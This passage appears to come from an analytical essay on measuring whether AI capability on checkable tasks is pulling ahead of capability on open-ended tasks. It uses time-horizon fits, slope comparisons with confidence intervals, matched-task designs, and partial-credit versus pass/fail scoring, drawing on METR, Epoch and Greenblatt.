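The ratio of time horizons compares the length of task a model can do in each kind of work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate a model's horizon, h, by fitting this curve to its results on tasks that take people a time t:

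P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ as in Epoch's capability formula

The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of about 0.6 for METR's tasks. The table assumes that β is 0.6 for both kinds of task and that all the tasks take people equally long. If β were only 0.3 for the open-ended tasks, the ratio would fall from 32 to 22, and the gap would be narrowing on this scale too.

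The cost row divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, a measure taken from METR's survey. It assumes that each attempt costs $5 and that an expert charges $100 to check each open-ended attempt. On these assumptions, a success last year cost $262.50 on an open-ended task and $5.56 on a checkable one. This measure shows the expense of checking, but it leaves out tasks that no earlier model could do at any price.

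The percentile row is based on assumed human averages of 80% on the checkable tasks and 60% on the open-ended ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. Percentiles are easy to understand, but they stop rising once a model beats everyone.

Evaluators can also express the gap as a lag, the number of months between checkable skill reaching a given level and open-ended skill reaching it. The lag depends only on when each skill reached that level, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. But the lag is slow to reflect recent changes. Suppose both horizons double every six months and the open-ended one is 24 months behind, which makes it 16 times shorter. If the checkable horizon then starts doubling every three months, it will be 64 times as long as the open-ended one after a year. The lag will still be 24 months, because open-ended skill will only have reached levels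 that checkable skill passed before it sped up.

### Why scores don't show the size of a gain

Test scores are mainly useful for ranking models. A model that scores higher than another on a good maths test is probably better at maths. But a rise from 40% to 60% isn't necessarily as large an improvement as a rise from 60% to 80%, because the extra questions may be much harder in one range than in the other.

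Statistical models don't remove this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same basic form. Under that assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% is as large as one from 50% to 73%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances between the AI models.

Time horizons are measured in hours, but nobody knows how much skill an extra hour represents. If the horizon on checkable tasks grows from 10 hours to 20 while the horizon on open-ended tasks grows from 1 hour to 4, the difference between them grows from 9 hours to 16, but the ratio falls from 10 to 5.

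Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. Suppose both scores start at 40%, and the checkable score rises to 70% while the open-ended score rises to 60%. If equal scores represent equal skill on the two tests, checkable skill has improved more on any scale that keeps scores in order. In the original example, the ranges 90–97% and 40–60% don't overlap, so we can't tell from the scores alone which gain was larger.

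When scales give conflicting results, the best one to use depends on what the model is for. A company that requires 95% reliability before delegating work could start delegating the checkable tasks this year but not the open-ended ones, so for its purposes the gap has widened. A team that picks the best of many ideas would get 50% more good ideas from the open-ended improvement but only 8% more correct answers from the checkable improvement, so for that team the gap has narrowed.

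### Subtracting the slopes

With results from more than two dates, an evaluator can fit a trend to each skill and subtract the slopes. If the slopes are in doublings of the time horizon per year, a positive difference means the ratio between the horizons is growing.

Suppose checkable horizons double 3.0 times a year, with a standard error of 0.4, and open-ended horizons double 2.0 times a year, with a standard error of 0.8. The difference is 1.0, so the best estimate is that the ratio doubles every year. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

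√(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.9.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.8. The ratio could be shrinking by 40% or growing almost sevenfold each year, so the calculation doesn't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.0 at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 1.0/2.8 = 0.36 for the difference. The checkable slope's standard error is already 0.4, so improving only the open-ended tests wouldn't be enough. Standard errors of 0.25 for each slope would be precise enough.

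More time helps a great deal. For n models released evenly over T years, the standard error of a slope is roughly

(s/T) × √(12/n),

where s is the typical distance between a model and the trend line, in doublings. Twelve models over two and a half years give a standard error of 0.4 if s is 1 and 0.8 if s is 2, as in the example. If releases continued at the same rate and both trends stayed straight, the evaluator would need about two more years of data.

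Testing the same models on both kinds of task can show sooner whether the gap is widening or narrowing. A model that is above the trend on one kind is often above it on the other, so calculating each model's gap and fitting a trend to those gaps cancels some of the noise. If the errors in the two slopes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the slopes would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

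Errors in estimating how long tasks take people don't necessarily cancel out. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks, using models from 2024, but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, though both sets consist of checkable technical work. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while the later model o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

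The researchers think inaccurate human times may explain the difference. They used annotators' estimates to assign about 4 minutes to the easiest group of SWE-bench tasks, but four of these tasks took METR's contractors about 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the times for easy tasks made weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. If one of the two sets had been open-ended, an evaluator could have mistaken this error for a rapid change in the gap.

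A single slope also assumes a straight trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well. If checkable progress is accelerating, the difference between the slopes depends on which years the evaluator includes. The data for recent years is also sparse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons grew from one hour to four during 2025, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range.

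The long-run slope is more stable. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and combined the new results with its old estimates for early models, the doubling time was still 196 days.

### Matched tasks

Even a precise difference between slopes might have little to do with checkability. Maths and negotiation also differ in the knowledge they require, the amount of relevant training data and the presence of an opponent. A matched design keeps the skill constant and changes only whether someone can check the result. For software, it could work like this:

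1. The evaluator collects programming tasks with thorough tests.
2. For each task, the evaluator prepares two versions with the same instructions, tools and budget. In one, the agent can run the tests as often as it likes. In the other, the tests are hidden.
3. Every model attempts both versions, in separate runs.
4. The same tests grade all the attempts, so no judge's errors affect the comparison.
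5. The evaluator calculates the difference between the two versions for each model and fits a trend to the differences.

Suppose an old model solves 40% of the tasks in either version, and a new one solves 70% with the tests and 50% without them. Because the two versions started at the same score and share a grader, performance improved more with the tests on any scale that preserves the order of scores. The gap between versions grew from 0 to 20 points. An evaluator would need about 185 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that change if each model attempted each version once. Fewer tasks would suffice if results on the two versions of a task were correlated.

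This design measures the benefit of being able to check one's own work, which separates Greenblatt's self-checkable tasks from his developer-checkable ones. It doesn't measure the effect of training on tasks with verifiers. A developer, but not an outsider, could measure that by choosing half of a group of similar fields at random, training a model with verifiers only in those fields, and comparing its improvement there with its improvement in the rest.

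A third design has different graders assess the same work. METR came close to this when it had maintainers review AI-written code. This design is more relevant than comparing unrelated fields. But the 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference between the trends runs from about −1 to 20 percentage points a year, and the difference could reverse on another scale.

### Trends in different domains

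Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of AI progress: its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months.

For the first three measures, the best fit used one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

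The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and maths, where RLVR is easy to use. If open-ended skill didn't speed up as well, the gap has probably been widening since 2024. WeirdML V2 can't show whether it did, because a program scores it too. Epoch suggests that progress on the benchmark may have stayed steady because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't emphasised. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

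The three measures aren't fully independent evidence, because they test many of the same skills. If newer benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than older ones did, part of the acceleration could come from the change in tests.

METR's July 2025 comparison of domains is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the few to put very different tasks on a common scale. METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

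| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR put computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning group. This agrees with the ratio, because a factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at four months each. The gap was large but fairly stable.

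Checkability doesn't explain most of that gap, however, because programs can also score computer-use tasks. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR also warns that it doesn't know whether performance on real tasks differs from benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a different rate.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes in another domain, making coffee in the real world. This is a single measurement, so establishing a trend would require repeating it on later models.

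Kwa and colleagues compared trends on tidy and "messy" tasks. They gave each task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that are common in real work, such as unclear feedback, limited resources or a changing environment. Each point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for task length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and messier halves.

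This is the best evidence here for a constant gap, but it has two weaknesses. All of the tasks had automatic scoring, and none rated above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Equal gains in percentage points can also be unequal on other scales. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% is 2.2 in log-odds, while a rise from 20% to 60% is 1.8.

### Greenblatt's estimates

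In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt's main estimate was that time horizons on self-checkable software tasks and on METR's suite differ by a factor of 20, though he considered a factor well over 100 plausible. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies were two to three times shorter than on METR's suite.

Together, these estimates put self-checkable tasks 40 to 60 times ahead of ordinary company work. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which is a lag of about 30 months if horizons on METR's suite double every seven months, or about 17 months if they double every four.

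Greenblatt had expected a factor of only about 4 between self-checkable tasks and METR's suite. The increase from 4 to 20 corrects his forecast but doesn't show that the gap grew fivefold, because he has no earlier measurement on the same tasks.

He gives a reason to expect that gap to grow. An agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working on a task of almost any length, so each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. He predicted that by the end of 2026, horizons on self-checkable software tasks would reach years or decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The measured gap could therefore depend heavily on the reliability level an evaluator chooses.

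The shortfall on company tasks, by contrast, "doesn't currently seem to be rapidly growing." If both views are right, AI is improving faster on self-checkable work than on everything else, and about as fast on ordinary company work as on METR's suite. The gap would then look stable to someone who measured checkable skill with METR's suite, but widening to someone who used self-checkable projects.

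These estimates are informal. As of March 2026, he put the horizon for self-checkable tasks somewhere between a month and several years.

### Partial credit and sudden success

A pass-or-fail score can hide years of progress, as in the 14-requirement reproduction test published in August 2026. The models had to reproduce an experiment in which a judge must identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A correct solution needs both a trained judge and a working game.

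GPT-3's output quickly drifted off the task. GPT-3.5 wrote a reasonable digit classifier but got other parts wrong. The first attempt to include a real version of the game was one of o1's. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which gave the two opponents the same goal.

The number of requirements that models met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. But almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, when most succeeded. With GPT-5.6, every attempt succeeded. Someone who recorded only passes and failures would have seen little progress for years and then a sudden new ability.

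A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them:

| Average partial credit | Chance of passing | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 50 |
| 80% | 4% | 76 |
| 90% | 23% | 67 |
| 95% | 49% | 46 |
| 99% | 87% | 12 |

If an evaluator gave partial credit for checkable work but graded open-ended work pass/fail, the gap would appear to widen and then close rapidly, even if both skills were identical throughout. The two kinds of work therefore need the same kind of scoring. Partial credit is better for tracking progress, while complete success matters more to someone who wants to use the result.

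The reproduction test doesn't show that open-ended skill in general is about to improve suddenly. Later models may also have seen the published experiment in training. When a task has no list of requirements, as in new research, a run of rejected attempts could mean either that models are nearly good enough or that they have barely improved.

### Widening, narrowing or too uncertain to tell

The gap may be widening because verifiers let developers reward good work in training and let agents correct their own mistakes on checkable tasks. The acceleration Epoch found in maths and programming fits this explanation, as does the slower rise in maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code. Greenblatt also sees judgment improving more slowly than general agentic ability.

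Each piece of evidence has a limitation. Epoch measured the checkable side but not the open-ended one, the difference in the maintainers' data may be due to chance, and Greenblatt's view is informal. In its June report, METR (2026) found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment than at work that is easy to verify, but this could be true whether the gap was growing or shrinking. A noisy judge would also make open-ended progress look slower than it is. Tracking success on tasks much messier than those of Kwa and colleagues would directly test the argument that the gap is widening. If the argument is right, success on these tasks should rise more slowly than on tidy tasks of the same length, when measured on more than one scale.

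The argument for a narrowing gap relies on rapid gains in some strategic and open-ended skills. In forecasting, which has no immediate answer key, a team of AI bots went from clearly worse than professionals in mid-2025 to nearly level with them in spring 2026. But developers can train on past forecasting questions, so the gain may reflect forecasting becoming checkable rather than open-ended skill catching up. Comparing models with people also shows only that open-ended skill is approaching the human level, and checkable skill could have moved even further beyond that level in the same period.

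Ceilings make narrowing look more likely than it is. Once a model scores 97% on checkable tasks, that score can rise by only 3 points, so any larger gain in the open-ended score will narrow the gap in percentage points. Time horizons have a similar limit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If checkable horizons keep growing but the tests can't measure the growth, open-ended capability will appear to catch up. Harder checkable tasks would show whether the gap had actually narrowed.

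The third position is that the data can't show which way the gap is moving. Someone could refute this with a series that covers the same models on both kinds of task, shows the gap moving in the same direction on several reasonable scales, and has a confidence interval that excludes zero. None of the evidence above meets all three conditions. The maintainers' reviews come closest, but their interval includes zero.

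A result of "cannot tell" does not show that the gap is constant. To show that two horizons grow at nearly the same rate, say within half a doubling a year of each other, an evaluator would need the whole confidence interval for the difference to fit between −0.5 and 0.5. Even if the measured difference were zero, the standard error could be at most about 0.25, less than a third of the 0.9 in the example.
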